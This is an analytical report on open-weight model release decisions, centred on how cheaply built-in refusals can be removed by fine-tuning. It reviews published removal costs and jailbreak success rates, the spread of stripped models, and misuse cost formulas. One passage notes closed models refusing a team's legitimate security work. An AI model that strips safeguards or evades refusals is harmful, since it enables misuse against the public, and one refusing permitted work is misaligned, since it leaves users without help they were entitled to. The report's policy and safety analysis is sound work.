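# The cost of removing safeguards as an input to open-weight release decisions

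## Open weights, safeguards and the decision to release

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training, and they hold everything the model has learned, from how to write code to which requests to decline. A language model converts a user's text into numbers and uses its weights in a long series of calculations to produce the next fragment of text. A closed model works the same way, but its developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and outsiders can use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API).

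OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics processor, while the smaller runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. Other models need far more hardware. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) points out that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, comes in 141 files and requires data-centre hardware. People who do not own such hardware can rent it.

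"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many releases described as open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for misuse because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

The usual way to repurpose an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. This takes far less computation than the original training. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time to train gpt-oss-120b on trillions of words and word fragments, and anyone who fine-tunes the model starts from the result and needs processor time only for the adjustment. Removing a model's refusals also takes relatively little computation. Anthropic needed about 2,200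 processor-hours to do it for GLM-5.3, a much larger model than gpt-oss-120b, according to Vonk. Fine-tuning can also be a major project. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Built-in and provider-side safeguards

Developers limit misuse with built-in and provider-side safeguards. Built-in safeguards are limits trained into the model, mainly refusal of harmful requests. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content and filtered hazardous biological material out of their training text. Provider-side safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans run by whoever hosts a model. Only the built-in safeguards come with the weights. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering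 both kinds so that one failure does not lead to misuse.

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network. An automated filter on the provider's servers can block the request before the model responds. If the filter lets it through, the model itself may refuse. If the model complies, the provider may still have a record of the exchange, can notice the same account returning to the same target, and can close the account. Anthropic screens requests for hacking and biological weapons in this way, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). If the person asking is a security tester hired by the company, the provider can verify this and grant wider access.

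When the same request goes to a model downloaded onto a private machine, no filter runs unless the user installs one, nobody else sees the exchange, and there is no account to close. The only obstacle is the model's trained refusal, and the user can remove it or download a copy from which somebody else has already removed it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, holds thousands of such copies.

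People can also run an open-weight model on a commercial host's servers, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point observes. The host can add its own filters, but a user who dislikes them can move to another host or to private hardware.

Safeguards on an open-weight model can be easier to bypass because users can change the weights, but also because the developer trained the refusals weakly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, and that the attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells the closed competitor, which is a reason for some caution. Still, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute,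 describes a similar experience with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose occasional refusals hardly slowed the testers. Vonk's breakdown of the Anthropic figures shows that the 64 percent came from a technique that needs no access to the weights, so it mostly reflects how lightly Z.ai had trained the refusals. Only the 100 percent required changing the weights. Better training might have lowered the 64 percent figure, but it is much less clear that it would have lowered the 100 percent figure.

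Hosted models are not secure either. The Second Key Update cites tests in which sophisticated attackers bypassed safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Users can also weaken built-in safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

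### Why release is permanent

A company that hosts its own model can switch it off if something goes wrong. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that two days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, after officials cited a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic responded by suspending the model worldwide. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the same month. An order to Z.ai could not have had the same effect, because the company does not control the machines on which other people run their copies.

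A developer that discovers a weakness after release can publish a corrected version, but this does not overwrite the copies people have already downloaded. Ordinary software has the same problem, but it is tolerable there because most users want security updates. With a model, the users whom the fix is meant to constrain have good reason to keep the old version. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access once the weights are out. Licences help little. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used by the military in China although the licence forbade it.

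Released models are hard to track because people modify them, combine them with other models and pass them on, often across borders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that this makes both their harms and their benefits hard to study.

A developer that withholds a model's weights this year can still publish them next year, when defences may have improved, but publication cannot be undone. This is a reason to gather evidence before releasing. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, since everyone who would have used the model well goes without it in the meantime.

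### Between secrecy and public weights

A developer has several choices short of publishing a model's weights. The AI company Thinking Machines, which has released its own open-weight models, describes most of them in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Read whatever the developer publishes about the model | Everything |
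| Hosted, vetted partners | Send requests, sometimes with looser limits | Screen, monitor, withdraw |
| Hosted, general public | Send requests within the provider's limits | Screen, monitor, withdraw, across many more users |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Change the model's behaviour without holding the weights | Monitor and withdraw, with less say over behaviour |
| Direct study by vetted researchers | Examine the model's inner workings | Enforce whatever terms the researchers accepted |
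| Public weights | Run, alter and redistribute the model | Publish new versions and advice |

Companies already combine general and restricted access. Anthropic offers one line of models in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was open to general customers, while Claude Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3, which it planned to publish, to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and says it held the weights back for two weeks to finish safety work. Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of the release.

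In hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar of these options, customers supply their own data and training methods, but the weights stay with the provider. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, concedes that it allows more misuse than plain requests do, but argues that it is less risky than releasing the weights publicly because the provider can still monitor users and cut them off.

The developer usually decides alone which form to choose. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025, and they contrast how companies reached the same decision. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It then assessed whether the result crossed its internal danger threshold and whether it went much beyond what existing open models could already do in biology, and concluded that it did neither. Within weeks,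 DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, so outsiders could not tell whether those models were just as safe, though they may have been. Documents that could serve as a common reference, such as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), have begun to appear.

Governments have often assessed open-weight models only after their release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, three weeks after the weights came out. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes officials in Washington still debating during those weeks how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had the most leverage over Anthropic's models, which were also the easiest to withdraw.

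### What openness offers

Scientific research is the benefit of open weights with the most direct support. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that several kinds of research on the inner workings, security and safety of models are impossible without the weights. Open weights also let a second team repeat an experiment on the same model, which closed developers make difficult when they retire old models. According to Thinking Machines, researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights. However, to trace a bias to its source, a researcher also needs the training data, which few developers publish.

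Competition from open-weight models is easier to observe than its value is to estimate. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). These models are cheaper for routine work. AISI put the cost of one long test, a simulated attack on a corporate network, at about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 on GLM-5.2, which got about as far. Attackers therefore save money too. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models reduce concentration in the chip market. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of how open-weight models affect the wider economy, so they had to reason from estimates for open-source software.

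Release is permanent because users hold their own copies of the weights, which also gives them privacy and local control. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data back to the developer, and no one can reprice the model, change it or take it away. OpenAI suggests that this could matter especially in global health, where money is short and records are sensitive. By contrast, when a developer stops a hosted model in an emergency, its customers lose access. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the suspension of Fable 5 had raised concerns about the reliability of American AI infrastructure.

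The broadest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that this is the clearest argument for them. Kapoor and colleagues argue more specifically that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for everyone who uses it, whereas people who hold a model's weights can decide otherwise.

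Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Those that publish weights still earn money from subscriptions and paid access, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The chipmaker Nvidia organised a statement supporting open AI, which 77 organisations signed in July 2026. Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

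The freedom to change a model's weights, which Kapoor and colleagues value, also lets users remove its safeguards. A clinic that adapts a model to its patients' language and a criminal who strips out its refusals both need to change the weights, and a developer cannot publish them for one and withhold them from the other. A developer about to publish therefore cannot count on refusals to restrain a determined user. But the developer cannot tell from how easily refusals can be removed how much harm the model could do without them, or whether the same help is already available elsewhere.

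## What the cost of removing safeguards is, and the argument built on it

The removal cost of an open-weight model is everything a person gives up to make the model stop refusing. It has five parts: compute, skill, data, lost capability and legal exposure. A dollar price usually covers only the compute, meaning rented or purchased processor time.

Skill can reduce the compute needed to remove safeguards. Anthropic used 2,200 processor-hours on GLM-5.3, which cost about $4,400, but estimated that a practiced team would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200, according to Vonk. Software can reduce the skill needed. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted copies of models on Hugging Face that had their safeguards removed. People published about 89 new copies a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the work came into use, and about 338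 a month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. A wider choice of open models may explain some of the growth, but the tool accounted for about half of the new copies.

The data needed for removal is easy to find, because removing refusals does not involve teaching the model a subject and so requires no expert material. Lost capability is harder to judge from outside, since a clumsy removal can leave a model that agrees to everything but answers badly. Anthropic's copy of GLM-5.3 with safeguards removed refused 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 percent, and did as well as before on science questions. However, a copy could do well on science questions and still do worse than the original on long tasks.

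Legal exposure is the risk that someone who removes a model's safeguards, or shares the resulting model, faces a penalty. GLM-5.3's licence adds little to this risk. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes its terms as close to the permissive MIT licence, apart from a clause that applies above 10 billion dollars. Hosting sites have been lenient too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 stripped models on Hugging Face, and the site had flagged only 16.5 percent of them for breaking its content policy. The flag is a label on the model's page, so a flagged model may stay available.

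### Costs that removal does not cover

Removing refusals makes a model comply with requests it would have refused, but does not make it more capable. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) judged that removing safeguards was probably extremely cheap. They were much less sure that a misuser could find the data to add a missing capability. They noted that some knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is public, but some is practical know-how that nobody has written down. If a developer has filtered hazardous biology out of the training text, someone who removes the refusals gets a model that complies but still lacks the knowledge. Adding that knowledge is part of malicious fine-tuning, which has a separate cost.

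Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure a model's willingness and ability separately. They ask it open-ended harmful questions and record how often it complies. They then test its knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with harmless multiple-choice questions, which models rarely refuse. They multiply the compliance rate by the rate of correct answers to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the estimate for the copy with its safeguards removed minus the estimate for the original.

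Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 60 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5 percent of the harmful requests. The product is 3 percent. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95 percent and leaves knowledge unchanged, the product becomes 57 percent and the safety gap is 54 points. The estimate is rough because a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score about 25 percent by guessing on four-option questions, unless the evaluator corrected for chance.

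Running the model also costs money, and unlike the cost of removal, this cost continues for as long as the misuse does. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, users of open weights replace the fees of a hosted model with spending on compute, engineering, maintenance and checking. Criminals have the same expenses, so somebody could download a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed for free and still have no machine able to run it. Models with between 3 and 8 billion weights can run on laptops and home graphics processors, which may be why they made up 41 percent of the entries 10a Labs found.

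Carrying out the harm also has costs, which include reaching victims, buying materials, moving money and avoiding arrest. A model can lower some of these costs. Chan and colleagues mention the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as a case in which small errors of method contributed to failed attacks, and a knowledgeable assistant might catch such errors. They also cite the opposing argument that the hardest step in a biological attack is testing whether an agent can spread, which is laboratory work that a language model cannot do.

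### One person pays and others download

A model's safeguards need to be removed only once, because whoever removes them can upload the result for others to find and use. Chan and colleagues discuss people who collaborate on fine-tuning and share the cost, so that each pays a small part. When someone uploads a copy without safeguards, that person has usually paid the whole cost of removing them, and later users pay nothing.

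10a Labs identified 3,471 models that had been stripped of their safeguards and published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged versions of such models, most of them compressed to run on ordinary hardware. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged versions, and the profile and models of one of the three have since disappeared from Hugging Face. But 10a Labs argues that taking a model down at its source removes only one of several copies, because others remain under different accounts, in different formats and on other sites.

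The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* were downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, or about 179 million times in total. The number of people who downloaded them is certainly much smaller, because one person can download many models or the same model many times, and a single popular model accounted for about 20 million downloads. Even so, the typical user of a model with its safeguards removed did not remove them personally.

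A developer estimating the cost of removal should therefore look for the lowest cost to anyone willing to share the result, including people with no interest in crime. 10a Labs found that 61 percent of producers had published only one stripped model, and that only 24 percent of producers also repackaged models. One company that sells access to unrestricted models commissioned a stripped model from an independent developer, and others then republished it 73 times.

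However, whoever first removes a model's safeguards may not share the result. An intelligence service that spent heavily on removal, for example, may prefer to keep the modified model to itself. As removal becomes more expensive, fewer people can afford to do it first, and those who can may have more reason for secrecy.

### When misuse pays

A simple model puts these costs together. A misuser acts when

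*p* × *G* > *R*/*n* + *C* + *H*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is what the misuser gains if it does, *R* is the removal cost, *n* is the number of people who share that cost, *C* is the cost of running the model and *H* is the cost of carrying out the harm, including the expected cost of punishment. For a misuser driven by ideology, *G* is the amount they would be prepared to spend for success.

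The table applies the formula to three misusers. All the numbers are invented.

| | Lone criminal | Gang | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success × gain | 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 | 20% × $500,000 = $100,000 | 30% × $50 million = $15 million |
| Running cost | $200 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of carrying out the harm | $1,000 | $60,000 | $5 million |
| Total cost, removing alone for $5,000 | $6,200: does not act | $70,000: acts | $5,105,000: acts |
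| Total cost, 1,000 people sharing the $5,000 | $1,205: acts | $65,005: acts | $5,100,005: acts |
| Total cost, removing alone for $1 million | $1,001,200: does not act | $1,065,000: does not act | $6,100,000: acts |

A removal cost of $5,000 would stop only the lone criminal, and only if nobody has shared a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. A cost of $1 million would also stop the gang, unless somebody else has already paid for the removal. Neither cost would stop the state, which might well have its own model that it would rather use.

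The other terms can matter more. If better policing or better-defended targets raised the lone criminal's cost of carrying out the harm from $1,000 to $2,000, the total cost with a shared copy would be $2,205. That exceeds the expected gain of $2,000, so the lone criminal would not attempt the harm even though a stripped copy was practically free.

Dividing *R* equally among *n* people is a simplification. Someone who downloads a finished copy pays none of the removal cost, but spends time finding the copy and risks running a stranger's file. The first person to remove the safeguards doesn't recover any of the cost when others download the result, so somebody must have their own reason to pay all of it. The formula also ignores the misuser's other options. A criminal who could earn nearly as much without the model gains only the difference by using it, and that difference depends on the baseline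 chosen for comparison.

Chan and colleagues reason in a similar way about populations of potential attackers. For most of them, the net benefit of attacking is negative. Cheaper fine-tuning leaves their motives unchanged but lowers their costs, so the net benefit becomes positive for some. It could also help governments catch attackers, which would raise the cost of attacking again. Chan and colleagues doubt that this would fully offset the fall in costs. Governments trying to trace an outbreak or a disinformation campaign mostly lack sensors in the right places, which a better model for processing information would not provide. They also face jurisdictional obstacles when attackers are abroad.

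Their conclusion is about the number of attacks. They allow that total damage could fall even as attacks increased, if defenders used the same models to find and fix weaknesses. They were also writing in 2023 about future models, since the models available then did not seem useful for the chemical attacks they took as their example.

### A harmless model and a dangerous one

The cost of removing a model's safeguards does not measure how dangerous the model is. A small model might tidy up prose and summarise letters but do nothing else well. Its developer has trained it to refuse requests about weapons, and anyone can remove the refusals at no cost. The stripped copy will answer questions about weapons, but its answers will be useless. In the formula, *R* is zero, which would make this the most dangerous model possible if removal cost measured danger. But *p* hardly changes, so nobody gains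 a reason to attack.

A model might be able to guide an amateur through an attack that kills thousands of people, and have safeguards that cost a million dollars to remove. Safeguards that expensive to remove would be an extraordinary technical success by the standards of existing open-weight models, but a wealthy extremist, a government or a reckless company could still pay to remove them. If any of them published the stripped model, amateurs could get it for free. The developer would have to be confident that nobody with a million dollars would both want to remove the safeguards and be willing to share the stripped model.

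The million-dollar cost would probably delay the appearance of a stripped copy, and defenders could use the time. If everyone able to pay also preferred secrecy, the safeguard might hold for years. The benefit comes from the delay and from how few people could remove the safeguard first, so a developer relying on it would need to estimate both.

### From cheap removal to withholding weights

People who want developers to withhold powerful models often begin with how cheap removal is. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give a recent version. They observe that people can strip safety training for a few hundred dollars, that developers lose every means of intervening once weights are public, and that the most capable models should therefore be available only to identified users under supervision. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

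1. Removing a model's built-in safeguards is cheap.
2. Built-in safeguards therefore do not stop determined misusers.
3. Without its safeguards, the model would add serious harm.
4. That harm would outweigh the benefits of release.
5. Release is irreversible.

The conclusion is that the developer should withhold the weights.

Toh and Jain do not apply this to every model. They want small educational models to have open weights, because these models can do only limited harm even with their safeguards removed. Removal is just as cheap for those models, so Toh and Jain's recommendations must differ because of the third and fourth premises, about harm and benefit. When removal is cheap, a developer has good reason to judge a model as if it had no refusals, but may still decide to release it.

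### Safeguards and casual misuse

The second premise holds for determined misusers, who can remove the safeguards or find a copy of the model without them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, while highly motivated misusers remain a concern.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds this distinction into a mathematical model of release decisions. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can remove the safeguards from a released model or find a substitute for a withheld one. Opportunistic adversaries act only if access is easy. In the mathematical model, built-in safeguards have no effect on sophisticated misuse but reduce opportunistic misuse by a fraction δ. As an invented example, if a release without safeguards would lead to 1,000 opportunistic incidents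 a year and δ were 0.6, a release with safeguards would lead to 400.

The opportunistic group also gains the most from a release. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a rate λ. After *t* years, release still adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) of capability for that group, where *q* is the model's full usefulness to it. The baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, so release adds about 39 percent of *q* after one year, because most of them would have found a substitute by then. Opportunists have a rate close to zero, so release adds nearly all of *q*. Commey chose these rates for illustration, but if they are even roughly right, safeguards work best on the group that gains most from release.

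Safeguards can also still restrain people who use a hosted copy. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Because GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, many casual users will reach it through a host, where the screening and monitoring can apply, though how much they apply depends on the host. 10a Labs, for example, found one commercial service that sells access to several models with their safeguards removed, including one at 20 cents per million input tokens.

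Stripped copies weaken the restraint on casual users but don't eliminate it. 10a Labs also counted 1,643 software projects built on stripped models, and classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as usable for good or ill. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the surge in new stripped models, and coincided with the growth of a service that made the models much easier to install. The timing is modest evidence that people use stripped models when it is convenient, and that even small obstacles keep some of them away.

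Safeguards can deter casual misusers only if the developer has trained them into the model properly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, although it judged the model's safeguards and security mixed overall. Nobody needs to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards to get help with tasks like these, so the cost of removing them is irrelevant there.

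Strict safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate work, which Commey calls friction. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's requests for help with security. It also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, when closed models had failed to help. Commey recommends measuring deterrence and friction separately, since a single refusal rate does not show whether the model refused malicious or legitimate users.

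Casual misuse matters more for some harms than for others. The damage from fraud and harassment depends on how many people commit them, so a safeguard that deters 60 percent of opportunists is worth having even if every professional gets past it. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the main worry is a few determined people, and the same safeguard is much less reassuring.

### Evidence for the other premises

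The claim that removing safeguards is cheap should be supported by a measured cost for the model in question, or for one of similar size and design, along with the model's performance after removal. The cost for a small model from 2023 is weak evidence about a very large one from 2026. Studies of removal across model sizes are better evidence.

A developer has to test a model with its safeguards removed to show that this stripped version would add serious harm. Dombrowski and colleagues found little sign in 2025 that developers were doing so. As far as they could tell from public documents, Meta and Alibaba had tested their models only with the safeguards in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations. Toh and Jain argue that testing a released model reveals little about its descendants, because other people will alter it, merge it with other models and connect it to tools. This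 objection is strong when a developer tests only the original model. It is weaker when the developer also strips and retrains the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, although no developer can anticipate every later combination.

The tests are also limited. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with answers checked by experts, but they knew of no such collection and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge are a poor guide to whether a person could complete an attack. Judging what a release adds also requires comparing what a person could do with it and without it, which is the subject of marginal risk.

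Weighing harm against benefit requires estimates of both. Commey writes the value of a release policy as

*W* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the benefit and *H* the expected harm at each moment (in the earlier formula, *H* was one misuser's cost). The factor e^(−ρ*t*) gives less weight to later years, and *I* is a one-time loss from irreversible consequences.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Each policy is best under some assumptions, and how often it is best depends heavily on the range of values the modeller allows. A reviewer therefore cannot use the formula to settle whether harm outweighs benefit, but can use it to identify what to estimate: how soon each group would find a substitute, how much the release would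 add for each, and how many people it would newly enable.

Fasano and colleagues illustrate how hard this is for a real model. They judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious hackers, but also say that the same capabilities can help defenders. The benefit to defenders would have to be measured separately.

The claim that release is irreversible needs the least new evidence, but how much extra weight the permanence deserves remains uncertain. Commey reserves *I* for losses that come from permanence itself and counts ordinary misuse under *H*, so that reviewers don't count the same harm twice. Commey also allows for one-time losses under controlled access, for example if someone compromises the provider, a political faction gains control of it, or many services that depend on it fail together. The baseline version of the model sets those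 losses at zero, and a reviewer who does the same should have a reason.

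## What removal has cost, and how the cost changes with model size

Published costs of removing a language model's built-in safeguards range from nothing to about $4,400. The lowest are for small models, and the highest is for one of the largest open-weight models of 2026.

In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models on one processor for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). Nine months later, Volkov did the same to Llama 3 (*Badllama 3*, 2024). This cost under 50 cents for the 8-billion-parameter model and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and the fastest runs took one minute and half an hour respectively. On a free online service, removing the smaller model's safety training took half an hour.

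The current case is GLM-5.3, which has about 750 billion weights. Its figures in the table come from Vonk's account of work that Fasano and colleagues published at Anthropic.

| Date | Model | Weights | Price | Price per billion weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat | Up to 70 billion | Under $200 | Under $2.90 | Safety training undone |
| January 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Undisclosed | Under $0.20 | Unknown | Complied with a wide range of harmful requests |
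| July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | Under $0.50 | Under $0.07 | Attempted 86 to 97 percent of harmful requests, up from 0 to 23 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | Under $2.50 | Under $0.04 | Attempted 91 to 100 percent, up from 6 to 40 |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 750 billion | $4,400, or an estimated $1,200 for a practiced team | $5.90, or $1.60 | Refused 2 to 12 percent, down from over 90; no loss on science questions |

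The ranges for Llama 3 cover categories of request such as harassment and cybercrime. They exclude requests for copyrighted text, which Volkov scored by a different standard.

The $4,400 cost of removal is far higher than the earlier studies would have suggested for a model of this size, even though Anthropic, which sells closed models, would benefit from a low figure. Anyone who rents the hardware can also check the figure.

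Unlike the other models here, GPT-3.5 Turbo does not have public weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes how researchers paid less than 20 cents to override many of the model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The brief concludes that hosted fine-tuning makes closed models nearly as risky as open ones. The provider can still monitor customers and cut them off, but it may fail to detect misuse, since the researchers also succeeded with training data that moderation tools did not flag.

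There is little evidence on what removal costs for models with a trillion weights or more. In early 2026 an independent researcher with about a month's experience in AI safety spent $650 on rented processors to work on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights. The researcher got detailed answers to all 16 of the harmful requests they tried at length, and guessed that a repeat would cost at most $150. The $650 is a rough indication of scale rather than a measured removal cost, because it also paid for a separate project on the model's political bias and the work did not produce a downloadable copy without safeguards.

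### Why the prices are hard to compare

The studies measure cost differently. Volkov's prices cover the processor time for a successful run but exclude what Volkov spent working out the method. The $200 figure for Llama 2 is the upper limit of a budget. Anthropic's price probably includes a large learning cost, since its estimate for a practiced team is much lower.

None of the prices includes wages. An engineer who costs $100 an hour and spends 40 hours on the job would add $4,000, nearly doubling the price for GLM-5.3 and multiplying the price for Llama 3 70B by about 1,600. For small models, then, the reported price is tiny compared with the value of the person's time, at least for the first person to do it.

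The studies also define success differently. Volkov counted any attempt to answer a harmful request as a success, and acknowledged that a model could score well by this measure while producing gibberish. The answers looked reasonable on informal inspection, but Volkov had not yet measured their quality. Anthropic counted refusals and also checked that the model still did well on science questions.

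Volkov tested the Llama 3 models' general ability and described it as on par with the originals. Most scores moved by less than three points, but on school mathematics problems the smaller model fell from 76 to 68 percent and the larger from 92 to 87. Some of this may be noise, because the tests were short approximations of longer ones. Even so, "no loss" slightly overstates how well a standard fine-tuning run preserved ability in 2024.

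How strictly the original model refuses also matters. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that GLM-5.2 may withstand hostile prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. It adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how robust. A developer therefore cannot infer the removal cost from a test with hostile prompts.

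Kimi K3 has as few safeguards against hacking requests to remove as GLM-5.2 did. Forkast describes an assessment in which K3 helped with offensive hacking without pushback. K3's weights became public on July 27, 2026, and it has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3.

### Larger models cost more, while methods get cheaper

A rule of thumb for the computation needed to train or fine-tune a language model is

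*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of text fragments in the training data. If the same data is enough to remove the refusals of a small model and a large one, the cost rises in proportion to *N*. Volkov's results fit this well. Llama 3 70B has 8.75 times as many weights as Llama 3 8B, and standard fine-tuning took 45 minutes instead of 5, or nine times as long.

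The data needed to remove safeguards seems to stay the same as models get larger. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same few dozen examples on models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and compliance rose sharply in nearly all the models that had initially refused reliably.

The cost of removal stops being proportional to model size when a model no longer fits on one machine. Dombrowski and colleagues could use their standard software on a machine with eight high-end processors to modify models of up to about 300 billion weights. For Llama 3.1 405B they had to build a separate setup, and one of their two removal techniques never produced a good result on it. Removing safeguards from models too large for one machine also takes more engineering skill, which the price of processor time does not include.

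Removing safeguards has become much cheaper. Lermen and colleagues spent up to $200 on a model with 70 billion weights in 2023, and Volkov spent up to $2.50 on one of the same size in 2024. These figures suggest about an 80-fold fall in nine months, but both are upper limits, so the true ratio could be quite different.

Volkov also gives a longer series for models of roughly equal ability, which falls from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The estimates work out at about 223 hours for the 2022 model and 5 minutes for the newer Llama 3 8B, a total fall of about 2,700 times. The 2022 model has 65 billion weights, while Llama 3 8B, which does about as well on a broad test of knowledge, has 8 billion. Smaller models therefore account for a factor of about 8, and faster methods for the remaining factor of about 330.

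The starting point of that series is unreliable because nobody measured the removal of safeguards in 2022. Volkov scaled up the 24 hours that another team had needed to train a 7-billion-weight model to follow instructions. Teaching a model to follow instructions is probably a bigger job than removing its refusals, so the factor of 330 is likely too high. Even a 33-fold fall would be steep for two years.

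In 2024, Volkov expected the cost of removing safeguards to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. Removing them from GLM-5.3 instead cost about 160 times as much per billion weights as removing them from Llama 3 70B, or 45 times as much using the estimate for a practiced team.

Computation alone cannot explain the higher cost. *GLM-5*, an article published on Hugging Face, describes an earlier model in the same line that has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them for each fragment of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces computation. If GLM-5.3 has the same design, one pass through the training data takes fewer operations than for Llama 3 70B. Most of the extra cost must then come from elsewhere, probably from trial runs, testing and renting enough processors to hold all the weights. Those costs shrink with practice and better software, so the 2026 price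 is weak evidence that removal has become harder.

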